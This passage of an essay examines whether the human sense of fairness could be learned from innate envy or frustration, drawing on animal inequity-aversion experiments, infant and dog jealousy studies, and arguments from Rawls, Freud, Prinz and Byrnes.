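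The refusals also don't fit the Fehr–Schmidt formula for inequity aversion. Suppose cucumber is worth 1, a grape is worth 3 and α is 1. If the monkey eats the cucumber, she is 2 behind, so U = 1 − 2 = −1. If she refuses it, her partner still has the grape, so U = 0 − 3 = −3. Accepting is better by 1 + α whatever the grape is worth, so a monkey that disliked inequality in the formula's sense would always take the cucumber. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, refusing an offer takes money away from the other player too. Brosnan and de Waal accepted that their monkeys couldn't change how the food was divided, and said they were looking for an evolutionary precursor to inequity aversion.

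Other researchers have suggested different sources of frustration. As Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, the capuchins in the original experiment took turns in the two roles, so a monkey offered cucumber might have received grapes in an earlier session. When another group tested eight capuchins without switching their roles, the monkeys seldom refused. But Brosnan and de Waal reanalyzed some of their data and found no sign that earlier grapes mattered, and a larger experiment with capuchins also supported their interpretation.

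### Disappointment with the experimenter

The monkeys might also have been reacting to the person holding the food. *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (Engelmann, Clift and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with nine chimpanzees. The chimpanzees got food by removing a tool from an apparatus and putting it back in another hole. They could see both better and worse food but always received the worse kind. A person chose the food for some of the chimpanzees, and a machine chose it for the others. Each chimpanzee was tested both alone and with a partner that received the better food.

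The chimpanzees refused food 26.1% of the time when a person handed it out, but only 2.4% of the time when a machine did. Another chimpanzee's presence didn't make them refuse more. With a person handing out the food, they refused most often when alone, perhaps because competition made them readier to eat when another chimpanzee was there.

Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees were disappointed in someone who could have treated them better. In *Do chimpanzees really care about equity?* (2017), a discussion on the International Cognition and Culture Institute's website, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that the experiment counts as strongly against simple frustration over food as against inequity aversion. The better food was equally visible in every condition, but the chimpanzees tolerated getting worse food from the machine.

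Guillaume Dezecache, who studies wild chimpanzees, objected in the same discussion that captive chimpanzees have probably learned that they can influence people but not machines, so they might have refused as a tactic. Engelmann replied that chimpanzees in Leipzig beg when they want food, and that none had begged during the experiment. Most refusals were quiet. The chimpanzee typically dropped the tool and went to sit in a corner.

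Byrnes could also argue that a person makes the better food seem easier to get, and so strengthens the craving. The comparison between person and machine is less reliable than the percentages make it seem, because each chimpanzee encountered only one of the two, and the groups of four or five animals might have differed in temperament.

Titchener and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 long-tailed macaques, which pulled a lever for food. Again, those that dealt with a person refused more often than those that dealt with a machine. The researchers thought disappointment with the person explained part of the pattern. They thought a partner's presence also had an effect, because the monkeys competed for food or because one monkey's behavior encouraged the other's.

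### Pooling the animal studies

Each experiment tests only a few animals, so it helps to combine the data from many experiments. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) asked researchers for the original data from 30 eligible papers on animals that could accept or refuse food. They analyzed 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including capuchins, chimpanzees, gorillas, crows and parrots.

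The table shows the estimates from their three comparisons, converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 2 means the odds of a refusal doubled.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for refusing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, compared with all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, compared with no better food | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
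| Better food goes to a partner, compared with only being on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The last comparison is the most important for Byrnes's loop, because it separates the effect of another animal getting better food from the effect of seeing better food. It covered 17 studies and showed no difference. Animals refused more when better food was present, but it didn't seem to matter whether another animal got it. Ritov and colleagues also found no significant effect of a partner's better treatment in chimpanzees or capuchins, or when they looked only at species in which earlier researchers had reported inequity aversion.

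This is good evidence that animals don't react strongly when a partner fares better in this kind of experiment, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest effect. For capuchins, the last comparison included only 30 monkeys, and the estimate was in the direction of inequity aversion, with an odds ratio of about 1.4. Ritov and colleagues couldn't obtain data from seven papers, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion. They also couldn't separate frustration over food from disappointment with a person, because only two of the studies used both people and machines.

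They left out dogs because dog experiments usually count how many times the animal obeys before giving up. In 2009, Friederike Range and her colleagues found that dogs stopped offering a paw sooner when they got nothing while another dog got food than when they got nothing while alone. This reaction looks more social than the monkeys' behavior, but it concerns getting nothing rather than getting less. The dogs didn't seem to mind getting bread while the other dog got sausage. McGetrick and Range (2018) report in *Inequity aversion in dogs* that animals typically don't object to getting more than another. An animal that objects only to getting less, which is half of the Fehr–Schmidt formula, might feel envy but wouldn't have much of an idea of fairness.

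Bonobos may be an exception to the negative results. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos and combined the results with data from an earlier experiment, for a total of nine bonobos. Both kinds of food were visible throughout. The odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got better food.

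Radovanović and colleagues then repeated the chimpanzee experiment with the six bonobos. The bonobos refused most when a machine gave a partner better food, but they didn't refuse more when a person did. Envy should have made them refuse more in both cases, and the researchers had no good explanation for the difference. Only three bonobos dealt with the machine, so I don't put much weight on either result.

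They also found that bonobos were more tolerant of inequality when their partner was one they often groomed, which is the opposite of what Tesser found in people. But this result was unstable, and a simulation suggested that the experiment had only a 28% chance of detecting such an effect.

People do react to social comparison in experiments like these. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found that children objected to unequal shares when another child was involved but not in a nonsocial version, whereas chimpanzees behaved the same in both. Adults react to social comparison less consistently. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) notes that people in Sanfey's ultimatum game also rejected many unfair offers from a computer, although no other person would have received the larger share. Some of what looks like envy in people may therefore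 be annoyance at a bad deal.

None of this rules out an innate envy circuit that evolved only in humans. But the best evidence for innate social circuits comes from other mammals, and if envy were as old as the circuits for aggression or seeking company, it should be easier to find in those animals.

### Jealousy in babies and dogs

There is better evidence that jealousy of a rival is an early or widespread social reaction than that envy is. In 1998, the psychologist Sybil Hart and her colleagues had mothers ignore their one-year-olds while paying attention to either a lifelike baby doll or a picture book. The babies protested more about the doll. Hart and Heather Carrington found a similar difference in six-month-olds in 2002.

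The book is an important control, because the mother ignores her baby in both cases. If babies minded only the loss of attention, they should be just as upset about the book. At six months, they also can't know much about shares or rules.

The baby's distress could still have a simpler explanation, a craving for attention that involves no idea of a rival. A mother who cuddles a doll and talks to it in a baby voice is showing her child what the child is missing, as Sally does when she drinks her juice, whereas a mother reading a book is not. By six months, babies have also had plenty of time to learn that good things follow when their mother attends to them.

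In 2014, Christine Harris and Caroline Prouvost adapted Hart's method for 36 dogs. The owners ignored their dogs while petting and talking to a toy dog that barked, whined and wagged its tail. They did the same with a plastic pumpkin bucket, and also read aloud from a children's book. With the toy dog, 78% of the dogs pushed or touched their owner, compared with 42% for the bucket and 22% for the book. About 30% tried to get between the owner and the toy dog. A quarter snapped at the toy dog, while only one dog snapped at the bucket and the book.

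The bucket makes simple craving a less likely explanation, because the owners petted it and spoke to it sweetly too. But a moving, barking toy is more interesting than a bucket, and some dogs may have snapped at the toy because it was strange. Most of the dogs sniffed the toy's rear end, so they may have taken it for a real dog, at least at first.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2018, Emanuela Prato-Previde and her colleagues compared dogs' reactions when their owner and a stranger paid attention to a fake dog. The researchers didn't find clear evidence of jealousy and questioned whether a fake dog was a convincing rival. In 2021, Amalia Bastos and her colleagues tested 18 dogs whose owners appeared to stroke either a fake dog or a fleece-covered cylinder behind a barrier. The dogs pulled harder on their leads when the object was the fake dog, even though they couldn't see the stroking.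 They pulled less hard when the fake dog was nearby but the owner wasn't interacting with it, so curiosity about the fake dog is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

An innate circuit could produce jealousy from fairly crude information. It would need signals that someone important is present, that another baby or dog is nearby, and that the important individual is attending to the other one. Unlike frustration over an empty shelf, this reaction could be directed at people, but it would be about attention rather than cookies.

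### A loop that starts with frustration

If Ben's first reaction is plain frustration, the loop would still explain why he is upset about the cookie, the swing and the bedtime, and why he later gets upset before he has worked out what he is missing. But he would tend to learn a different concept, because frustration also occurs when nobody has anything, while the earlier example assumed an innate reaction that occurred only when Alice had more.

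Suppose Ben's cortex represents "I want it and can't have it" and "she has more than I do" whenever each applies. The update rule and the learning rate of 0.3 are unchanged.

| Event | Reaction | "I want it and can't have it" afterward | "She has more than I do" afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets more cookies | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The ice-cream stall is closed | 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Alice gets the long turn on the swing | 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
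| Rain cancels a trip to the beach | 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Alice gets extra spinach | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The predictor gives more and more weight to being thwarted and less to the comparison with Alice. Ben can still learn that she has more than he does, because he can count, but the innate reaction would no longer single out that comparison. Adults and other children might have to do that by talking about who got more.

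Frustration can cause aggression, but it also doesn't determine whom Ben gets angry with. In 1966, Nathan Azrin and his colleagues rewarded pigeons with grain for pecking. When the rewards stopped, the pigeons attacked another pigeon restrained nearby, even though it hadn't caused the loss. A frustrated Ben might likewise shove Alice just because she is there.

Byrnes answers that people come to dislike whoever seems to cause their unpleasant feelings, and then look for an excuse to blame them. Some real quarrels do seem to start this way. But Ben would then end up blaming Alice, because she has the cookie he can't have, even if she never asked for it.

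Engelmann's chimpanzees seemed to react badly to someone who could have treated them better. If people do too, whether that reaction is innate or learned, Ben would be angry with whoever handed out the cookies rather than with Alice. Her second cookie would matter mostly because it showed him that he could have been given another one.

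## What envy cannot supply: indignation, impartiality and norms

Byrnes's loop begins with a reaction to having less than someone else, or to going without something one wants. Neither reaction distinguishes a fair division from an unfair one, so a child who learned only from them would form the wrong concept.

### Fair inequality and unfair equality

Unequal shares can be fair if, for example, Alice earned her second cookie, missed lunch, or gave up her turn on the swing for it. Giving the children one cookie each would be unfair to Alice if the cookies were payment for washing the dishes and she did all the work.

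People sometimes object to unfairness that benefits them. In 1962, the psychologists J. Stacy Adams and William Rosenbaum hired students as interviewers and told half of them that they weren't qualified but would get the full hourly rate anyway. Those students completed more interviews per hour than the rest, possibly because they felt they had to earn the money. They may also have wanted to prove that they were competent, so the result isn't clear evidence of guilt about overpayment.

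Some people also pay to punish unfairness toward strangers. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, one player divided 100 points with a second, who had no say. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first player, who lost three points for each point spent. When the first player gave away less than half, about 60% of the third players paid to punish.

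But an onlooker with 50 points is also behind a player who has kept all 100, so some onlookers may have been envious. In 2013, Eric Pedersen and his colleagues reported an experiment designed to avoid problems with earlier ones. Victims of unfairness punished the person responsible, but witnesses didn't. The witnesses felt more envy of the selfish player's gains than anger at the behavior. People clearly judge that strangers have been wronged, but it is less certain how often they feel strongly enough to act on it.

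Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom (2017), in *Why people prefer unequal societies*, argue that people object to unfairness rather than to inequality itself, and that they prefer fair inequality to unfair equality. Part of their evidence is a survey in which Michael Norton and Dan Ariely asked roughly 5,500 Americans to describe an ideal distribution of wealth. On average, people wanted the richest fifth to own about 32% of the wealth and the poorest fifth about 11%, although they could have given every fifth 20%.

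The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because the richest fifth of Americans owned about 84% of the wealth. People who want that share to be 32% could still dislike most of the inequality they live with. An article on the website Evonomics makes the same general argument but adds that people have a particularly strong motive not to get less than anyone else. That motive could well be envy.

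The meaning of "equality" also matters. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *The poverty of psychology* (2017), which criticizes the paper, Chris Bertram points out that for the philosopher G. A. Cohen, equality itself might require paying someone extra for an unusually hard job. An egalitarian could therefore agree that Alice should get more for washing the dishes. This is a good reply on behalf of egalitarians, but it doesn't make an innate circuit's task easier, because Ben can't judge Alice's extra cookie by comparing cookies, whether we call it a fair inequality or a deeper kind of equality.

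Fehr, who helped devise the inequity aversion formula, now argues with Wu that concerns about fairness depend heavily on whom people compare themselves with, what they think people deserve, local norms and early experience (*An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, 2026). Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) argue that even children care less about the amounts than about whether the person dividing things treats everyone as an equal. Children accept unequal results if the procedure gave everybody the same chance.

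### Freud and Rawls on envy

In *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1921), Sigmund Freud tried to derive the demand for justice from envy. He imagined an older child who envies a new baby and wants to push it aside. The parents love both children, so the older child can't stay hostile without suffering for it. He gives up hope of being the favorite, identifies with the other children, and insists that nobody else be the favorite either. Freud thought the same happened at school, where children loudly demand equal treatment.

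Unlike a simple envy circuit, Freud's account explains why Ben might accept a rule that also restricts him. If every child gives up the chance of a bigger share on condition that the others do too, their separate envies produce a general rule. But this truce between rivals would give Ben no reason to follow the rule when he could take a cookie unnoticed, or to care about children in another town. The truce also requires equal shares, so it doesn't explain why he should accept that Alice earned more.

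The philosopher John Rawls had a different objection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined envy as hostility toward people who are better off, even though their advantage takes nothing away from us. An envious person will give something up to make them worse off, as Ben does in the Fehr–Schmidt formula when his α is above 1. Resentment can feel much the same, but people who resent having less must believe that an unjust institution or someone's wrongful conduct caused it, and be prepared to explain how. In Rawls's view, a feeling is moral because of the explanation a person would give for it, not because of the sensations that come with it.

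Rawls thought Freud had mistaken resentment for envy. Children who compete for their parents' affection arguably have an equal claim to it, so they may already feel unfairly treated when they protest. If so, Freud's explanation of where the sense of justice comes from assumes that children already have one.

Rawls accepted that people often use talk of justice to disguise envy. He suggested checking whether they apply the same principle when they aren't involved or would lose by it. Ben would pass this test if he also protested when he got two cookies and Alice got one.

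The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on envy notes that critics have long claimed that envy motivates egalitarian views of justice. Rawls answered that people would choose his principles even if they felt no envy. His answer shows that an argument for equality doesn't need envy, though the people who make such arguments may still feel it. He conceded that a demand for strictly equal shares of everything might come from envy.

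### The circularity objection

Rawls's account of resentment leads to an objection to any theory in which indignation teaches children what fairness is:

1. Indignation is anger at treatment that a person regards as wrong.
2. To regard something as wrong, a person needs a concept of wrongness.
3. So nobody can feel indignation before they have that concept.
4. So indignation can't be the signal from which they first learn it.

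If the objection is right, Byrnes's loop can't begin even partly with indignation, as it did in his 2019 version. One reply is to deny the objection's second step. Philosophers who study emotion often say that fear represents something as dangerous, but a mouse can be afraid without having a concept of danger. Perhaps indignation can likewise represent something as unfair without requiring a concept of unfairness.

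Bollard (2023), in *A more thought-ful ape*, considers a view like this while discussing a book by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell. They think people have innate moral emotions, including resentment, and learn norms that fit those emotions. Bollard suggests that resentment represents a low offer in the ultimatum game as unfair, and notes that on many theories this kind of representation doesn't require language or specific concepts.

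This works for fear because simple detectors can recognize some dangers. Unless an innate circuit could also recognize an unfair offer before any learning, the reply avoids the circularity only by bringing back the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes has to address this problem, but Bollard doesn't, because she is describing adults who already live by fairness norms.

A better reply accepts all four steps and starts with anger rather than indignation. In 1990, Michael Lewis and his colleagues taught babies between two and eight months old to pull a string that turned on a picture and music. When the string stopped working, many of the babies made angry faces, though they can't have had much idea of justice. Rawls himself allowed for this kind of anger, since he thought a complete egoist could be enraged at being cheated but couldn't resent it.

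Learning could later turn this anger into indignation. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, Kelly describes a family of theories in which people attach learned rules to basic emotions. In these theories, a learned rule adds to the emotion's triggers and directs the resulting behavior toward particular punishments. In Byrnes's terms, a predictor of anger would come to respond to the concept "unfair." Ben's face might flush as it did when he was a baby, but he could now explain that his grandmother had broken her promise.

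This reply answers the objection but weakens the original proposal. If a broken string can make Ben angry too, he can't learn what is unfair from his anger alone. His anger can make him care about unfairness, but he gets most of the concept from somewhere else.

### From anger to blame

Prinz, who argues in *Is Morality Innate?* that morality is not innate, requires more than anger. In his view, people treat a rule as moral if they are disposed to blame others who break it, even in cases that don't involve them, and to feel guilt or shame when they break it themselves. Ben's anger about the cookies meets only part of the first condition. He would also have to be angry when someone cheats a child he doesn't know, and feel bad about taking two cookies himself.

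Prinz thinks people can develop these dispositions from four ingredients that aren't themselves moral. The first is ordinary emotion. When children misbehave, adults punish them or withdraw affection, so the children come to feel bad about misbehaving, and this may be how guilt starts. The second is the ability to take someone else's perspective, which lets Ben feel angry on another child's behalf. The third is the ability to have feelings about feelings, such as anger at someone for showing no remorse. Fourth, Prinz accepts that people may be innately inclined toward some useful behaviors, such as returning favors, which cultures then turn into moral rules.

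If he is right, the circularity objection is much weaker. Ben wouldn't need a concept of wrongness before he could blame people, because once he was disposed to feel angry when others acted in a certain way and guilty when he did so himself, he would already regard acting that way as wrong.

Rawls's example of a man from a strict religious sect shows where he and Prinz disagree. The man was raised to believe that going to the theater is wrong. He no longer believes it, but he still feels uneasy there. Rawls says this isn't real guilt, because the man won't apologize or resolve to stay away. If he also felt a flash of anger at other theatergoers, Prinz's definition would seem to imply that he still partly condemns them. People would ordinarily describe the man more as Rawls does, but Prinz's definition may better fit how a child first acquires a rule, long before the child can defend it.

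The evidence that emotions produce moral judgments is mixed. Prinz cites an experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often." People then read short stories and judged the characters more harshly if the story contained the word. Some even condemned a character who had done nothing wrong. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled many experiments on disgust and moral judgment in 2015, they found only a small effect, which a bias toward publishing positive results could explain.

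Prinz also points to psychopaths, who have weak negative emotions and, in an experiment by James Blair, didn't distinguish moral rules from conventions. But in a 2012 study by Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues, prisoners who scored high for psychopathy made the distinction about as well as other prisoners when all were told in advance how many acts on a list were wrong only by convention. Psychopaths may know the difference but not care, which suggests that emotions matter more for motivation than for the concept of moral wrongness.

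An episode from around 1800 shows how hard it is to tell anger from indignation. Victor, a boy of about twelve, had apparently grown up alone in a French forest. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, wanted to know whether he had a sense of justice. After Victor had done his lessons well, Itard scattered his books and dragged him toward a closet used for punishments. Victor usually submitted to punishments he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took the bite as proof that Victor could tell justice from injustice.

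Prinz doubts it. Victor expected praise and got an attack, and even rats can react violently when punishment suddenly replaces an expected reward. Itard had also been punishing him for stealing, so Victor had already had some moral training. Victor accepted other punishments, which he presumably disliked too, so his reaction does show more than simple anger at being thwarted. But he could have learned when to expect punishment. Itard would have had better evidence if Victor had objected when he saw someone else dragged to the closet.

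Anger that depends on expectations is closer to indignation. If people get angry when someone treats them worse than they have learned to expect, local custom will affect what angers them. This could help explain why the Machiguenga accepted low offers that many Americans would reject. But expectations can't fully explain fairness, because people who have always received less than others can still come to think this is unjust.

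### Wanting approval

Prinz explains children's rule-following mostly by punishment. In November 2025, Byrnes proposed a second motive, which he calls Approval Reward. He thinks the compassion / spite circuit produces it when someone's feelings are directed at oneself. If Ben likes and admires his grandmother, he finds it rewarding when she seems pleased with him or what he is doing, and unpleasant when she seems displeased. Byrnes used to treat the wish to be liked or admired as a separate drive, but now regards it as one effect of this reward.

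Another effect is that people follow norms. If Ben's grandmother beams when he gives Alice half of his cookie, sharing becomes rewarding, even though it leaves him with less to eat. The reward depends on whose approval it is. Byrnes thinks this is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Byrnes also thinks that imagining approval gives a faint version of the reward, and that most people imagine it constantly, often without noticing. This could explain why Ben might leave the last cookie alone in an empty kitchen. He knows nobody will find out, but he still pictures his grandmother's face. Byrnes compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside.

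Approval Reward therefore gives people a reason to obey rules that require them to give something up, which envy can't do. But it doesn't determine what the rules are. Byrnes's examples range from honesty to baggy jeans, and in a family that admired grabbing, Ben would learn to grab through the same reward.

It also has trouble explaining why people punish others. Kelly points out a similar weakness in theories based on imitation, which explain why people follow norms more easily than why they enforce them. Byrnes had suggested that if your friends admire honesty, criticizing a liar makes them associate you with honesty. A reader replied that this works only if people already know that those who value honesty punish liars. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, people couldn't infer what a punisher valued, so nobody would expect approval for punishing and nobody would start.

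The reader added that sympathy for victims might have led people to punish harmful acts, but that people also punish harmless ones, such as dressing badly. Byrnes answered with a two-step account:

1. **Anger comes first.** Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents can buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so the friend-or-enemy value for Beth in Alice's brain shifts toward "enemy." Alice gets angry and may try to punish her. She doesn't need anyone's approval to do this.
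2. **Anger becomes a signal.** Everyone notices that people turn on those who do things they dislike. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects this, so getting angry now seems rewarding.

Carol might work herself up into real anger or just act as an angry person would. Either way, the account explains how enforcement could begin without a norm and then spread to matters that harm nobody.

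Some experiments support the second step. In 2007, Robert Kurzban and his colleagues found that people spent roughly three times as much to punish a selfish stranger when the other participants would learn of it as when they were anonymous. In 2016, Jillian Jordan and her colleagues found that people placed more trust in those who had punished selfishness than in those who hadn't, and that the punishers were in fact more trustworthy. The participants were adults in societies that already had many norms, so these experiments show that punishment works as a signal now, but they don't show how it started.

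Byrnes acknowledges that the first step is incomplete, because he hasn't worked out how being thwarted changes the friend-or-enemy value. The reader found the account plausible if Byrnes could fill this gap. The account also falls short as a theory of fairness, because Beth does nothing wrong by wanting sushi and Alice's anger enforces only Alice's own preference. Such a theory has to explain what makes people angry at the same acts, and at acts that are actually unfair.

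Shared interests could help explain how the first norms arose. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* presents approval and disapproval as less harmful ways to teach, because a scolding hurts a child less than eating a poisonous mushroom. The paper also addresses where the first norms came from, drawing partly on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's work on early human cooperation. When a group hunted together, everyone was there when they divided the meat, so anyone who took too much would have done so in front of all the people who lost by it. The hunters would then have been angry at the same person without needing a rule about shares.

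The paper also suggests that people might learn to value approval through ordinary reinforcement. If a smile usually comes before food or help, the smile itself could become rewarding. A learned reward can keep its appeal for a while after it stops being useful, so the fact that children want approval even when it brings them nothing doesn't show that the desire is innate.

### Learning whom a rule covers

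Approval and punishment could teach Ben that he shouldn't take Alice's cookie. He still has to work out whether the rule is about Alice, about cookies, or about everyone and everything they might share. Adults explain some of this, but they can't list every case.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children can use a few examples to infer how broadly a rule applies, with the same kind of reasoning that helps them learn words. If someone shows a child three dalmatians and calls each one a "fep," the child will probably conclude that the word means dalmatian. If it meant any dog, it would be a strange coincidence that all three were dalmatians. Under what is called the size principle, the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples gains the most support, and its advantage grows with each example.

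The calculation is simple if every case that a rule covers is equally likely to come up. Suppose Ben is one of four children. There are 12 ways in which one of them can get more than another, and Ben is the one with less in three of them. He is considering two rules:

- **The selfish rule:** nobody may get more than Ben. It covers 3 cases.
- **The general rule:** nobody may get more than anybody else. It covers 12 cases.

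If adults call something unfair three times, and Ben is the one with less each time, the chance of getting those examples is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, under the selfish rule. Under the general rule it is (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728. If Ben found the two rules equally plausible beforehand, he should now consider the selfish one 64 times as likely as the general one. But if an adult then tells him off for taking more than Alice, the selfish rule can't explain it, which leaves only the general one. A real child would allow for adults' mistakes, so one such example might not be enough to rule out the selfish rule, but a few could be.

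In experiments published in 2016, Nichols and his colleagues showed adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. Some saw only people doing something, such as putting an object where it didn't belong. Others also saw people failing to correct what someone else had done. The first group tended to infer that the rule covered only what people do themselves, while the second thought it also covered what they allow to happen. In recordings of parents talking to young children, the researchers found that nearly all the parents' prohibitions concerned things the child had done. Children could therefore learn, rather than inherit, the idea that doing harm is usually worse than allowing it.

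The participants were adults who already knew many rules, so the experiments show that people can reason this way, but not that toddlers do. The method also requires a learner who can consider the general rule, which means Ben has to be able to think of himself as one child among several. If he has that ability, he can learn impartiality from a few corrections, and it doesn't have to be part of his envy.

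### Caring about strangers

A child could know that a rule protects everyone and still not mind when someone harms a stranger by breaking it. Sympathy might provide the missing motive. If Ben sees a child crying because she got no cookie, the compassion / spite circuit could make her distress unpleasant for him, and he might then get angry at whoever caused it. Rawls thought that if you care about someone, you are disposed to be indignant when a third person treats them unjustly, just as you are to grieve if they die.

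But sympathy can also work against fairness. In 1995, Daniel Batson and his colleagues told people about a seriously ill ten-year-old called Sheri, who was on a waiting list for treatment. People could move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed help more urgently or had waited longer. Among people asked to imagine how Sheri felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective. Those who moved her up tended to agree that this was less fair, so they were knowingly setting fairness aside to help her.

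Sympathy also responds to suffering whether or not anyone has done wrong. Ben might feel just as sorry for a child who dropped her cookie as for one whose brother took it. Without a rule, he can't tell that only the second child was wronged.

### What each ingredient covers

| Feature of fairness | What could supply it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Minding a smaller share | Envy or frustrated craving | Also objects to shares that are fair |
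| Anger at a person | Anger at being thwarted or treated worse than expected | Can fall on someone innocent |
| Guilt about taking too much | Punishment by adults, Approval Reward | Works equally well for rules about clothes |
| Punishing rule-breakers | Anger, later the wish to display one's values | Nobody has explained how being thwarted makes someone an enemy |
| One rule for everyone | Inference from examples | Someone has to provide the examples |
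| Concern for strangers | Sympathy | Favors whoever has one's attention |

None of these ingredients explains why effort, need and consent should affect what people deserve. Approval can pass on a group's views about them, but the group must first have formed those views. People might have formed them because they faced similar problems. A band that gave nothing to the members who hunted would soon have fewer hunters. That could explain why effort is rewarded, but it's harder to see how it could explain why a sick member who can't hunt should get a share.

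Approval Reward also does not easily explain why people defend an unpopular victim. Byrnes can say that they are seeking approval from someone else, such as a historical figure or an imagined reader. That may often be true, but if the approval can come from anyone they admire, the theory will fit almost any act of conscience.

Finally, people think of fairness differently from fashion. They accept that it would be fine to wear pajamas to the office if everyone there approved, but many would say it is wrong to cheat someone even if everyone approves. Prinz thinks children learn this difference from how other people react. A child who wears pajamas to school may face some teasing, while one who starts a fight faces real anger and may also see someone cry.

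## How fairness develops in children, and which explanation fits

Psychologists can test where fairness comes from by studying when children start to care about it and whether this differs between societies. If babies expect people to share equally before they have seen much sharing, they probably didn't learn to expect it. Experience must have shaped their expectations if these differ between societies. Researchers have found some evidence of both.

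### Three explanations

Rawls suggested that the sense of justice might resemble the sense of grammar. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't state the rule it breaks. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser developed this comparison into the theory of a universal moral grammar. Their best-known examples involve a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but not to push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. Few can explain the difference. Mikhail thinks they unconsciously apply rules about intentions, means and side effects, and that children know these rules without being taught.

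Trolley cases are about harm, but the cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard has an evolutionary explanation that concerns sharing, published with Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber in 2013. If early humans could choose whom to hunt with, a hunter who kept too much of the meat would have lost his partners to someone more generous, while one who took too little would have gone hungry. People would have done best by offering each partner about as much as that partner could get by hunting with someone else. Partners who contributed equally would then have received equal shares, and those who contributed more would have received more. Baumard thinks this competition for partners gave people an innate sense of fairness.

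Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, make the most direct claim about babies, that they may have a core concept of justice. They consider this compatible with moral grammar but say that extending moral grammar to infants' sense of fairness will take more theoretical work.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks the ability to think about norms comes mostly from culture. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she argues that people inherit general learning abilities, which other animals share, and that children learn to think about norms through their dealings with other people. She calls abilities acquired this way "cognitive gadgets." Genes might still contribute, but mostly through small changes to mechanisms that other animals also have.

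Byrnes's loop is a third explanation. In his version, children inherit certain reactions and use them to learn the concept, a process that psychologists call bootstrapping. In their simplest forms, the three explanations make different predictions:

| | Innate concept | Cultural learning | Bootstrapping from envy or frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Children expect fairness with very little experience of sharing | Children expect it after seeing or taking part in many divisions | Children first need many experiences of getting less |
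| Order | Children notice unfairness to others as early as unfairness to themselves | The order depends on what children see and hear | Children mind their own smaller share first |
| Culture | Infants start out alike everywhere | Differences can appear as soon as children start learning | Early reactions are alike, but later rules differ |

### What one-year-olds expect

Babies can't say what they think is fair, so researchers measure how long they look at things. Babies tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, such as a toy that seems to pass through a solid wall.

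Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, showed 47 infants films of an actor sharing crackers or milk between two people. A black screen hid how much each person received. The infants then saw one picture in which both people had the same amount and another in which one had much more, such as three crackers to one. They looked at the unequal result for 10.6 seconds on average and at the equal one for 8.1. When the pictures showed the food without the people, the infants looked at both for about the same time, so they didn't simply prefer uneven pictures.

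Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) ran two experiments with live scenes instead of films. In one, 19-month-olds watched a woman give two toys or cookies to a pair of talking giraffe puppets. The infants looked for 19.5 seconds if she gave both to one giraffe and 13.4 seconds if she gave one to each. The difference disappeared when the giraffes were motionless and silent, and when the woman merely lifted covers to reveal what each giraffe already had. The infants therefore seemed to expect a person to share equally, rather than expecting two similar giraffes to own the same amount. Adults in the ultimatum game similarly object less to an unequal split if a random device chose it.

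In the other scene, which used no puppets, an experimenter asked two women to put away some toys and later gave each of them a sticker. The 21-month-olds looked for 58 seconds if one woman had done all the tidying while the other played, and for 30 seconds if both had worked. When the toy boxes were opaque, so that the experimenter couldn't see who had worked, the difference disappeared. Each group had only nine infants, but other researchers found something similar at 17 months. The University of Auckland's *Infants as young as 17 months expect fairness and equity* (2018) reports that infants looked longer when a puppet that had done more of the work took fewer sweets, but not when it took more.

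These results fit Baumard's account well, because he predicts that people will care about who contributed what. But toddlers hear a lot of praise for tidying up, so they could also have learned that rewards go to those who help. Sloane and colleagues leave open whether infants have an innate norm of fairness or have learned rules about how people usually share.

Infants' expectations also seem related to their own behavior. After the films, Schmidt and Sommerville had a stranger ask each infant for a toy. Of the 12 infants who handed over the toy they liked better, 11 had looked longer at the unequal split. Of the 14 who handed over the toy they liked less, 12 had looked longer at the *equal* split. The second result is odd if all 15-month-olds have an innate expectation of equality.

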